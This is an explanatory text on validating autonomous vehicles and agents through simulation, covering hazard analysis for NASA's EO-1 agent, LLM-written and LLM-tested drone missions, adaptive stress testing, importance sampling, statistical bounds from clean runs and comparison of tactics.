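The harbour survey's missing rule about listening for ferries was discovered in the same way. An ordinary run can reveal a wrong line of code because the agent executes it, but an omission leaves nothing to execute. Measuring how much of the code a rehearsal has exercised doesn't help either, because the measurement covers only code that has been written.

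In hazard analysis, engineers start from a harm, such as a drone falling out of the sky, and work backwards to everything that could cause it. The causes become scenarios, and the absence of the harm becomes a pass condition. Nobody has to guess which rule is missing, but the method depends on listing the right harms and causes.

### Hazards on a satellite

*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* (Chien, Cichy and colleagues, 2003) describes how engineers prepared to give an agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, partial control of NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, which was already in orbit. The agent would recognise events such as volcanic eruptions in the satellite's images and plan new observations. The software had three layers. A planner scheduled activities on a timescale of tens of minutes, an executive turned them into detailed commands within seconds, and the satellite's existing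 flight software carried out those commands or rejected them.

Specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems studied the agent and the commands it could issue, and listed ways it might damage the spacecraft. For each hazard, they looked for safeguards in the ground team's procedures, the planner, the executive and the flight software. The team built every safeguard that took reasonable effort and scheduled it for testing.

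Overheating was one hazard. Hyperion, one of the satellite's cameras, can't stay on for longer than 19 minutes. The ground procedure was to look for a turn-off command after every turn-on command and verify that the gap was short enough. The planner treated turning on and turning off as parts of a single activity with a maximum length. The executive timed the camera and switched it off if it had been on too long. In the notation used for the harbour survey, the pass condition is:

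G (on → F[0,19min] off)

The ground procedure is a static check for an omission. Once someone realizes that a turn-off command could be missing, a simple program can check every file for that omission without running a simulation.

The other safeguards need their own scenarios. If the planner always schedules the turn-off command, the executive's timer never has to act, so even a thousand successful runs don't show whether it works. To test the timer, engineers have to give the executive a plan without the turn-off command.

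Sunlight was another hazard because it could damage the instruments. The planner scheduled spacecraft turns only while the instrument covers were closed, and the executive would not start a turn if the covers were open. The flight software would abort any attempt to point the instruments at the Sun. Chien and colleagues didn't consider this abort foolproof, so they wanted the agent to avoid issuing such commands.

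The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's rules. This saves work and guards against slips in hand-written code, but an error in a rule is copied into the check meant to catch it. The paper appears to contain an example. According to its text and the comments in the printed code, Hyperion's cover must be open during calibration, but the planner's rule and the generated check both require "closed". This may be only a slip in the paper. If the real software had the same mistake, neither the planner nor the executive would detect it, because both would use the same wrong condition.

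An outside comparison can catch an error of this sort. The engineers had the planner write command sequences for observations the satellite had already made, and compared them with the sequences human operators had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the operators might have been following a constraint that nobody had put into the planner. Experienced operators often follow rules they have never written down, and comparing the sequences is a practical way to find them. The engineers also compared the agent's predicted telemetry with the satellite's real telemetry.

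Most of the simulated tests had to run on ordinary workstations. These tests could check the agent's model of the spacecraft but not its timing, because much of the software's behaviour appeared only with the flight operating system. The automated tests detected crashes and violated constraints. Software to check whether the agent had achieved its goals was still in development and in limited use.

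The team planned to follow the simulations with a period of shadow operation, in which the agent would run on the satellite and receive real telemetry while a software bridge blocked its commands. Engineers would inspect those commands on the ground before letting the agent take control. The paper explains how to derive checks from hazards, but it was written before the flight, so it can't report how many faults the checks caught.

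### Missed faults and false alarms

A check can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and a single success rate doesn't show which of these errors it makes. Recall is the share of faulty plans that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged plans that are faulty.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 command files, of which 20 are faulty. A check flags 18 of the faulty files, so its recall is 90 per cent. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Only 18 of the 67 warnings are real, so the precision is 27 per cent, even though the check misclassifies only 51 of the 1,000 files.

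Missed faults can lead to the loss of a spacecraft, so operators usually accept many false alarms in exchange for high recall. *Command Errors* cautions that people who dismiss the same warning every week get into the habit of dismissing it. Before a software upgrade on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory (the Curiosity rover), a check gave false warnings that command files were written for the wrong version of the flight software, but after the upgrade the same warnings were true.

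Many rules have the form "don't do X in condition Y". Finding X in a file is trivial, but the state of Y may be unknowable until the vehicle is under way. The note therefore recommends a third result besides pass and fail, for when the check finds the command but can't test the condition. Someone can then follow up with a simulation. Reporting "pass" in such cases could hide a fault, and reporting "fail" would add to the false alarms.

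Static checks can't establish whether a plan does what its author intended. Someone has to run the plan and compare the results with that intention. If the spacecraft makes its own decisions, they have to run it many times.

### Missions written by a language model

Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, measured how many faults static checks leave for simulation to find. In their system, a language model writes a drone program from a request in ordinary English. The first stage checks the program's syntax, whether the drone's software has the functions that the program calls, and whether the program appears to match the request. If the program passes, the system runs it in a flight simulator, and the second stage examines the flight. If the program fails at either stage, the system sends a diagnosis to the model, which writes a new version that starts again from the first stage.

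The main experiment used five types of mission: delivery, farm survey, cable inspection, radio-tower inspection, and searching for a target and then tracking it. The researchers ran each type ten times and allowed up to 15 attempts per run. The model wrote 293 programs in all. Of these, 151 looked correct and passed the first stage, but 103 of those, about two thirds, flew incorrectly and failed the second.

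The researchers also ran the system with one stage switched off. Without the flight check, delivery drones flew straight into a building in eight of ten runs, farm surveys started from the wrong side of the field in all ten, and tower inspections flew at the wrong altitude or left gaps between lanes in all ten. Without the program check, four of ten search missions called functions incorrectly or called ones that didn't exist. With at most four attempts per run, 44 per cent of runs succeeded with the program check alone, 56 per cent with the flight check alone, and 88 per cent with both.

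In the main experiment, 44 of 50 runs succeeded (also 88 per cent), compared with 17 of 50 when the model had a single attempt and no checks. Part of that gain comes from the extra attempts. It is also hard to see how the full system could do equally well with four attempts, when tower inspections in the main experiment took an average of 12.8 attempts.

The researchers also tried 20 simpler navigation tasks, such as flying a square at a set height. Each task had a known correct path, so an ordinary program could compare the flight with it, allowing an error of two metres at each waypoint. An existing system that already used feedback from a simulator completed 11 tasks on its own and 19 with AeroEval. The one task it failed with AeroEval was one it had previously completed.

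A language model judges flights in the five main mission types, which have no single correct path. It receives a list of positions and a written description of the obstacles, but has no tool for calculating distances. The researchers compared its verdicts with experts' verdicts on 15 flights. The experts rejected 12 flights, and the model accepted three of those, a miss rate of 25 per cent. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 53 per cent. The model raised no false alarms, but only three of the flights were good.

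This weakens the main result, because a run counts as a success if AeroEval accepts the program, whether or not an independent expert would. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge accepts a quarter of all bad flights and a generator submits four of them, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, assuming the judge's errors are independent. A few lines of ordinary code could measure the distance between the drone and the building exactly and give the same answer every time.

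Each attempt cost about three US cents with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025 that both wrote the programs and judged them. Successful runs took between two minutes and 2.4 hours, and simulation took up most of that time on the longer missions. With a newer Google model, 47 of 50 runs succeeded. After an expert had reviewed three of the accepted programs, the researchers flew each one once on a small real drone. All three worked, but the flights took place in an open field with no buildings that the drone could have hit.

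### Language models that write the tests

Language models can also write scenarios, which might help with omissions by suggesting situations the developers hadn't considered. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSimTest, a system that does this using about 200 reports of real drone incidents. One model uses the relevant reports to describe an environment, a mission and the properties to test. After a person reviews the description, other models turn it into files for the drone and the simulator, and another analyses the flight log.

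The researchers generated 25 scenarios for five uses, such as search and rescue. Two of the researchers, who had years of experience with drones, judged all 25 relevant and useful. Some included details that developers often overlook, such as weak GPS reception under trees. But many were similar. For instance, flying through a flooded area and flying through smoke both tested obstacle avoidance. A system that works from past incidents is also likely to favour dangers that people have already encountered.

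Models can generate made-up commands or values, so a program checked every generated file against rules such as a maximum altitude of 400 feet. All 25 mission files and all 25 simulator files passed. The check was static and most of the files were for hypothetical drones, so the result doesn't establish that the scenarios would test what they were meant to test. The available simulators also couldn't reproduce some descriptions, such as one of a drowning person who moves with the river. If a translating model drops such a detail, the file is still valid but no longer includes the threat.

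The test properties were often too vague to serve as pass conditions. For a flight over New York in a 15 m/s wind, the model proposed the property "Flight Stability in Wind" but set no limit on how far the drone could tilt or drift. Such a test could fail to reveal an omission even if the scenario called for the missing behaviour.

To test the log analysis, Duvvuru and colleagues injected a different sensor failure into each of seven flights, and the model identified all seven. But they don't describe any logs without a fault. A model that reported a fault in every log would have got the same score, so the experiment measures recall but not the false alarm rate.

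*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a colleague, describes an early design in which a language model would study a failed run, suggest a cause, and write new scenarios to investigate it. The paper reports no tests of the design. In its example, a drone following a missing person through a forested canyon loses sight of them near dense foliage, while the wind is gusting and the GPS signal is poor. The follow-up scenarios might have stronger gusts, a different route for the person, or a GPS signal that fades earlier.

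Agrawal and colleagues warn that the model may invent an explanation, misread the scenario, or confidently attribute the failure to one cause when there were several. They want it to report its uncertainty and tie each explanation to particular signals and times in the trace, so a developer can check it. They also want every follow-up scenario to be able to disprove the explanation. In the canyon, a developer could repeat the flight with the same gusts and a good GPS signal, then in calm air with a poor one. If the drone keeps the person in sight both times, neither the gusts nor the poor signal is enough on its own to cause the failure.

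## How are threats chosen, and how many successful runs are enough?

A developer who has seen a drone lose its target in gusty weather knows to simulate gusts. A team preparing a new mission has no such failure to work from, so it must decide which threats to simulate, how strong and how frequent to make them, and how many successful runs to require before launch.

### Turning a threat into a model

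A threat model specifies where the threat is, what it can do, when it acts and how it reacts to the vehicle. Each entry can be a single value, a range, or a probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value. For a ferry in the harbour survey, the team might write:

- **Position:** the ferry follows its charted route, up to 30 metres to either side.
- **Capability:** its hull and propellers reach four metres below the surface, and it travels at six metres per second.
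- **Timing:** it leaves every half hour, usually within two minutes of the timetable and at worst 20 minutes late.
- **Reaction:** none, because the crew can't see a vehicle under water.

How a threat reacts matters much more when the threat is hostile. The crew of a missile battery might keep its radar off until an aircraft is close. If the simulated radar is always on, the agent can detect it early and fly around it, so the rehearsal never tests what the agent does when a radar comes on at short range.

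The entries can also depend on one another. Strong wind makes ferries late and raises waves that can spoil a GPS fix. If the simulator draws the delay and the quality of the fix separately, it will seldom combine a very late ferry with a bad fix, although real storms cause both together.

Recorded data can supply the distributions. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a driver cutting in front of a self-driving car using two numbers, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They took the distribution of both from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. For each combination, they calculated how hard the self-driving car would have to brake and compared that with how hard human drivers brake. In a high-risk case, fewer than one in a hundred recorded drivers braked as hard as the car would need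 to. In the model, the other car changes lanes at constant speed along a fixed curve, whatever the self-driving car does.

Sometimes a team has no data and has to assume a limit. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck by adding errors to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. They assumed, rather than measured, a random error along the road with a standard deviation of one metre plus 2 per cent of the distance, and argued that a truck whose sensors do better than this should be at least as safe. Their errors average zero, so the argument may not hold for a real sensor that always places the other vehicle a metre too far away. That error is within the limit but never cancels out.

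When an opponent studies where aircraft fly before placing a missile battery, the placements have no stable frequency to measure. The team can instead define a range of possible positions, such as every hilltop with road access within 40 km, and look for the ones that defeat the agent.

### Picking, sampling and combining

The simplest way to choose scenarios is to ask experts. They can include a rare danger that random sampling would probably miss and explain why each scenario is there. Liu and colleagues used this method for one of their two tests, which they compare to a human driving test. Its 14 scenarios represent 71.5 per cent of the crashes in the urban setting they studied. Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, passed six. It avoided pedestrians in all 50 cases at a crosswalk, but failed in 26 of the 33 cases where someone crossed elsewhere.

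Results like these show weaknesses but not the failure rate on real roads, because the researchers deliberately included more difficult cases than a driver would meet. Experts may also favour dramatic dangers, although Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 per cent of crashes involving self-driving vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws every value from its distribution. Its great advantage is that the share of failed runs estimates the probability of failure in the simulated world. But if the agent is reliable, nearly all the runs will be uneventful.

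A designed experiment spreads a small number of runs over the combinations of conditions. Suppose the survey team wants to vary four conditions, each with three settings. Testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 runs, but the following nine runs include every possible pair of settings:

| Run | Tide | Beacon receiver | Ferries | Battery at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weak | working | on time | 100% |
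| 2 | weak | silent | 10 min late | 90% |
| 3 | weak | repeats last reading | 20 min late | 80% |
| 4 | average | working | 10 min late | 80% |
| 5 | average | silent | 20 min late | 100% |
| 6 | average | repeats last reading | on time | 90% |
| 7 | strong | working | 20 min late | 90% |
| 8 | strong | silent | on time | 80% |
| 9 | strong | repeats last reading | 10 min late | 100% |

Run 8 combines a strong tide with a silent receiver, the pair that carried the vehicle into the nets. But it reveals that fault only if the receiver fails near the bend, so the time of failure should be a fifth condition. The plan also covers only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. The nine runs would miss a fault that makes the vehicle surface under a ferry only when the tide is strong, the receiver is silent and the ferry is ten minutes late.

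### Searching for the likeliest failure

An automated search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues designed one such method, adaptive stress testing, to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). The search looks for probable failures because almost any vehicle fails if the simulated world is hostile enough. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve at the last moment, but engineers learn little from a crash that no software could have prevented.

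At each time step t, the environment does something that the agent can't control, such as a gust or another pilot's turn. Call this disturbance x_t, and call the state of the simulated world s_t. The threat model gives the probability of each disturbance in that state, p(x_t | s_t). The search tries to solve this problem:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in failure.

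A search program plays the environment and learns by trial and error:

1. It starts a run from a fixed initial state.
2. At each step it chooses a disturbance, and the simulator advances.
3. It adds log p(x_t | s_t) to its score. Adding logarithms ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying probabilities.
4. If the run ends in failure, it adds a large bonus. If not, it subtracts the miss distance, which is how far the run was from failing.
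5. It credits the final score to the choices along the way and starts again.

The miss distance guides the search before any failure has been found. A run in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart is a better starting point than one in which they pass three miles apart.

The program also has to divide its effort between choices that have scored well and choices it has hardly tried. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the choices as a branching tree. Among the choices already in the tree at a given point, it takes the one with the highest value of

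Q + c √(log N / n)

Q is the choice's average score so far, N is the number of visits to that point in the tree, n is the number of times the program has taken this choice there, and c sets the weight on exploration. A rarely tried choice has a small n, so its value rises until the program tries it again. The program also occasionally adds a new choice to the tree.

### Near misses in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the simulation, pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time. A run failed if it produced a near mid-air collision, in which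 two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The researchers received the prototype as a compiled program and could neither read nor set its internal state. They therefore had the search choose a random seed, rather than a disturbance, at each step. The search could return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds from the start. This works only if the simulator is fully repeatable.

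The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25. It may have missed failures in the other encounters, because a search can't show that none exist.

Several of the failures came from unlucky timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between an instruction to climb and the pilot's response. By the time the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was overhead.

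With three aircraft, the search exposed a fault in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of systems coordinates which aircraft will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft gets conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they fly around it. In the failures, all three got conflicting messages, received the same instruction, and flew towards one another without gaining vertical separation. The search found this fault without prior information about it, but the ACAS X developers already knew of it.

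Other failures had more to do with the simulation than with ACAS X. In some, a pilot suddenly dived or climbed toward another aircraft that was about to pass safely. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before any instruction, which makes such a blunder less likely, but the simulator didn't model the effect of these alerts. A search for likely failures depends on the threat model to determine how likely each failure is.

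Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds to look for encounters in which only one failed. Among 2,700 starting situations, they found ten that could lead to a near collision only with ACAS X and 22 that could lead to one only with TCAS. A rehearsal team could use this method after a software change to search for failures that the old version didn't have.

The 18 per cent measures the search's success and does not directly show how often pilots would meet such an event. Lee and colleagues cite almost six million simulated encounters from another source, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

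### A truck that passed 2,000 random runs

Warner and colleagues, three of whom work for Torc Robotics, used adaptive stress testing on a commercial product, the planner of the company's truck. In simulations where a car cuts in front of the truck, random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs.

Nearly all of these collisions followed a similar pattern, because once the search finds an error sequence that causes a collision, little pushes it toward a different one. The researchers therefore tried a second method, which trains a generative model on the 30 per cent of error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, generates new sequences from it, and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from much more probable errors. Those nine are probably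 more useful than the first method's 284 to a team that intends to fix the most likely faults first.

Even these nine included four collisions that the planner couldn't have prevented at the end, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### Counting dangerous runs at the right weight

Searches find failures but distort their frequency. *Importance sampling* also makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, but it then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in the threat model and q(x) the probability with which the team actually simulates it. After n runs, the estimated failure probability is

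P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

F is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, and p/q is the run's weight. If the team simulates a scenario 500 times as often as it would really occur, each failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose the survey vehicle's beacon receiver fails on one mission in 1,000. The team makes it fail in half of 2,000 simulated runs, and the vehicle enters the net zone in 300 of those 1,000. Each of these 300 runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated chance of such an entry is 300 × 0.002/2,000, or 0.03 per cent. With ordinary random sampling, the team would need about 10,000 runs to see three such entries.

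The correction works only if q is above zero for every scenario that can cause a failure, but the estimate can still be unstable if q is very small for scenarios that matter to it. Suppose one vehicle enters the net zone with its receiver working. The team simulated working receivers only about half as often as they occur, so that run has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. It adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, more than three times the contribution of the other 300 failures together. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare outputs of language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the simulation produces many failures.

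The best-known use of the method in self-driving is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers simulated traffic from records of real driving and trained a neural network to decide when another driver should do something dangerous. A long drive contains thousands of decisions, and a run's weight is the product of the p/q ratios for all of them. If every ratio differs from 1, the product can become enormous or tiny, which makes the estimate useless. To avoid this, the researchers let only the most critical vehicle depart from normal behaviour, and only at selected moments, so almost every ratio was exactly 1.

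They trained the network in a similar way, discarding the moments when no crash was near. In the basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78 per cent of the time steps. On a related task, ordinary reinforcement learning without this step made no progress because so few of the moments were informative.

The basic experiment needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent than in normal traffic, but after weighting, the estimate agreed with the normal rate. For a 25-kilometre trip, the speed-up was 940. The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that normal traffic would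 have required over 20 million. These comparisons exclude the computing needed to train the network.

Liu and colleagues, from the same University of Michigan group, later used the approach to estimate Autoware's crash rate over complete laps of a simulated town. They first checked the traffic model, whose simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Autoware crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The close match in human crash rates is good evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically around each other, but weaker evidence that they do so around a self-driving car.

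*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the group's simulator, reports 4,160 crashes per million miles for Autoware. It lists about 6,000 test drives, while Liu and colleagues report about 3,500, though both give the computing time as 936 hours. Whatever the reason for the difference, the crash rate is better read as "a few thousand" per million miles than as a figure accurate to three significant digits.

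The laps also revealed a bug that the 14 chosen scenarios had missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path, encountered an error and stopped permanently. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

### What 3,000 clean runs are worth

Suppose the survey team samples scenarios at random, without any weighting, and every run passes. If the probability of failure in the simulation is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

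p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten clean runs give a bound of 26 per cent, 100 give 3 per cent, and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent. If the agent failed in more than one in 1,000 simulated missions, 3,000 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate could be far lower than 0.1 per cent, so the bound is not an estimate of how often the agent fails.

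A few runs without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem. In a demonstration on a test track, Liu and colleagues put a Tesla with Full Self-Driving through ten cases, and it passed them all. The cases weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, a car that fails one case in five would have an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten. The researchers say they only wanted to show that such tests are feasible. The truck planner's 2,000 runs without a failure support an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on its failure rate, which is compatible with the collisions that the searches found.

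Simulating 3,000 five-hour surveys at 20 times real speed takes 750 hours of computing, or 15 hours split across 50 machines. Running them on one set of the vehicle's own hardware would take 625 days. A team therefore has to collect its statistics on ordinary computers and keep the hardware for a few selected runs.

If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives bounds of this kind for any number of failures. The bounds don't depend on how complicated the robot or simulator is, but they do rely on assumptions that are easy to break.

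The runs have to be independent. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times with the same seed gives only one independent result. A subtler mistake is to vary the ferries but reuse a single recording of sonar noise, which leaves the agent almost untested against other noise. Runs picked by hand or by a search shouldn't be counted either. Weighted runs need a different calculation, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) is an attempt to provide one that holds for a limited number of samples.

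The scenarios also have to come from the right distribution. Suppose the vehicle fails on 1 per cent of missions with a very late ferry and never otherwise. If the simulator makes ferries very late on 2 per cent of missions, the simulated failure rate is 0.02 per cent, and the team has a better than even chance of 3,000 clean runs. If ferries are that late on 20 per cent of real missions, the true failure rate is 0.2 per cent, twice the bound.

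Finally, the software has to stay the same throughout the runs. If run 2,400 fails and an engineer repairs the fault, the count returns to zero. Repeated repairs also raise the chance that a faulty version passes by luck. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 runs. If a team tests up to 20 such versions and launches the first to pass, it has about a 63 per cent chance of launching one of them. Vincent and colleagues show that choosing the best of several candidates requires a correction. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of versions, which for 20 versions roughly doubles the runs each one needs.

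A team can also satisfy the bound with no failed runs and still miss a serious fault. If the receiver fails near the bend on one mission in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random runs never include the failure. The bound of 0.1 per cent is still correct, but an engineer who understood the tide would have found the fault in an afternoon with one chosen scenario. A team therefore needs chosen scenarios and searches as well as random runs.

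### Why more runs can't remove model error

All these figures concern the simulated harbour. To say anything about the real one, the team needs to know how different the two are. One measure is the *total variation distance*, written δ. Take any event that a trace can show, such as "the vehicle enters the net zone", and compare its probability in simulation with its probability in reality. δ is the largest difference for any event. Failing the mission is one such event, so

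P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + δ

With 3,000 clean runs and a δ of 2 per cent, the 95 per cent bound on real failure is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 per cent. With 30,000 runs it falls to 2.01 per cent, and with three million to 2.0001 per cent. More runs reduce only the first term, because they give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the simulator but don't correct the simulator's errors, such as a simulated tide that is too weak at the bend.

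So more simulation eventually becomes a waste of time. With a δ of 2 per cent, 600 clean runs already give 2.5 per cent, and the remaining runs could lower that by half a point at most. A day of measuring the current at the bend would probably help more.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every difference between the simulated and the real harbour makes the mission more likely to fail, though some differences are harmless. A complete trace of a five-hour survey at ten steps per second has 180,000 time steps, and a statistician could probably tell a real trace from a simulated one by the sonar noise alone. That would put δ close to 100 per cent and make the bound useless, even if the noise had no effect on the mission. The team can get a more useful δ by comparing only what the pass conditions depend on, such as the closest distance to the nets, the area mapped and the battery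 level at the end.

Even then, δ is seldom known, because measuring it takes real missions. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) proposes comparing the simulator's predictions with the real system's response in N randomly chosen situations and recording the largest discrepancy. The confidence that at most a fraction ε of situations have a larger discrepancy is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This is the zero-failure formula applied to real experiments instead of simulated runs. For an ε of 2 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the team needs 149 real experiments. The result is also a distance, such as three metres, so the team must still work out how a discrepancy of that size affects the probability of failure.

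*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives bounds on the gap between simulation and reality that hold with a stated probability, but part of its proof assumes an upper limit on how much random trials vary. A team preparing for a single survey of one harbour will rarely have the data to justify that limit, because more often it will have only a few earlier dives and an engineer's opinion.

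None of these calculations account for threats that nobody modelled. Suppose a contractor left a mooring chain hanging across the fourth lane last week. The chain isn't in the threat model, so the vehicle can't hit it in any of the 3,000 runs. Importance sampling can't weight it, and adaptive stress testing can't choose it as a disturbance. An estimate of δ from last year's dives also omits the chain, although the true δ includes it by definition.

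A simulation can still surprise the people who built it by combining things already in the model in new ways. Nobody expected Autoware to get stuck in the roundabout, but the model already included the cars and roads involved. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered other vehicles' manoeuvres and the layout of the road but left out conditions such as weather. Their crash rates therefore contain no information about ice, however many tests they ran.

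## Can rehearsal show which tactic is better?

A simulator can be too inaccurate to predict how often a tactic will fail and still be good enough to show which of two tactics fails less. If the simulated battery drains slightly too fast, both tactics will fail more often than they should, but the better one will probably still fail less. Other errors affect one tactic more than the other. If the simulated tide at the bend in the harbour channel is too weak, whichever route keeps the agent there longer will look better than it is.

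### Two routes through the same 1,000 harbours

Suppose the survey team is choosing between two routes. Route A covers the six lanes from west to east, and Route B from east to west. The team draws 1,000 scenarios at random and runs both routes through each one, with the same tide, ferry delays, equipment faults and seeds. Each source of chance has its own seed, so conditions are the same for both vehicles even though they do different things at different times.

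Route A fails 12 times and Route B fails 20 times. In eight of the scenarios, both fail:

| | Route B passes | Route B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Route A passes** | 976 | 12 |
| **Route A fails** | 4 | 8 |

The two routes get the same result in 984 of the 1,000 scenarios, so only the other 16 help show which is better. Route A succeeds where Route B fails in 12 of them, and the reverse happens in four. Route A's failure rate is therefore lower by (12 − 4)/1,000, or 0.8 percentage points.

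The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary if the team repeated the whole experiment with new scenarios. For paired runs it is

√(12 + 4 − (12 − 4)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.40 percentage points

If the team had treated the two sets of runs as unrelated, the standard error would have been

√(0.012 × 0.988/1,000 + 0.020 × 0.980/1,000) ≈ 0.56 percentage points

Pairing helps because some scenarios make both routes fail. If each route were tested on different scenarios, one might get more of these by chance. The team would need nearly 2,000 unpaired runs of each route to match the precision of 1,000 pairs.

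The paired difference is twice its standard error, so an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from just above zero to 1.6 points. The unpaired interval runs from −0.3 to 1.9 points, which includes zero, so it doesn't show which route is better. But the paired interval is rough because it is based on only 16 disagreements. If the routes were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 16 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 7.7 per cent of the time. The team therefore has fairly good evidence for Route A, but it would be wise to run another 1,000 pairs if the choice matters.

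The count also treats all failures alike. If the vehicle ends up in the nets in Route A's four extra failures but only gets home a few minutes late in Route B's 12, most teams would prefer Route B. The team should therefore read the traces of all 16 runs. The traces may also show that Route B fails only in a strong tide, in which case the better route depends on the day's forecast.

### The luckiest of twenty routes

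When a team tests many tactics and picks the one with the best score, that score overstates how good the tactic is. Suppose the team tries 20 routes that all fail on 2 per cent of missions, and tests each on its own 1,000 random scenarios. Each route should fail about 20 times, but some will fail less often by chance. On average, the luckiest will fail only about 12 times, so the team would report a failure rate of 1.2 per cent for a route that really fails 2 per cent of the time.

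Route A's result of twelve failures means much less if the team picked the route from 20 candidates than if it considered only two. Testing every route on the same scenarios reduces the problem, because a run of easy scenarios then helps them all, but an individual route can still get lucky. The remedy is to rerun the winner on scenarios that weren't used to choose it, and to report only those results.

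Chance can also mislead a learning agent. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, who worked on simulated opponents for training fighter pilots, found that their agents sometimes received undeserved rewards and punishments because a simulated missile hits only with a certain probability. A well-judged shot that happened to miss counted against the agent. They proposed accounting for the hit probability in the reward. A team comparing fixed tactics could do the same by counting a shot with a 70 per cent chance of hitting as 0.7 of a hit, whether or not the simulated missile hits.

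Some simulators leave out chance. According to *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics* (2024), a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US military develops tactics for its fourth-generation fighters with software called the Joint Air-to-Air Model. A user specifies the manoeuvres and weapon shots, and the same inputs always produce the same result. Experts run it repeatedly to find tactics that work. A tactic can't win by luck in such a simulator, but its success may depend on the exact starting positions, so it needs testing from others as well. The thesis applies reinforcement learning to make the search less tedious and more creative.

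### Learning to attack air defences

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Two American projects applied this to air combat around 2020. Their agents are now dated, but the problems the developers met still affect learned tactics.

The first was a study for RAND, an American research institute. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a prototype to help planners develop ways of attacking surface-to-air missile sites. They connected open-source machine-learning software to AFSIM, a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator, and trained agents on highly simplified missions.

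The agents learned to cooperate. For example, strike aircraft took advantage of the effect of a jammer or decoy on a missile site. But the simpler learning methods were inefficient and prone to collapse, in which an agent loses what it has learned. A newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reduced this problem by limiting how much the agent's network could change in each update.

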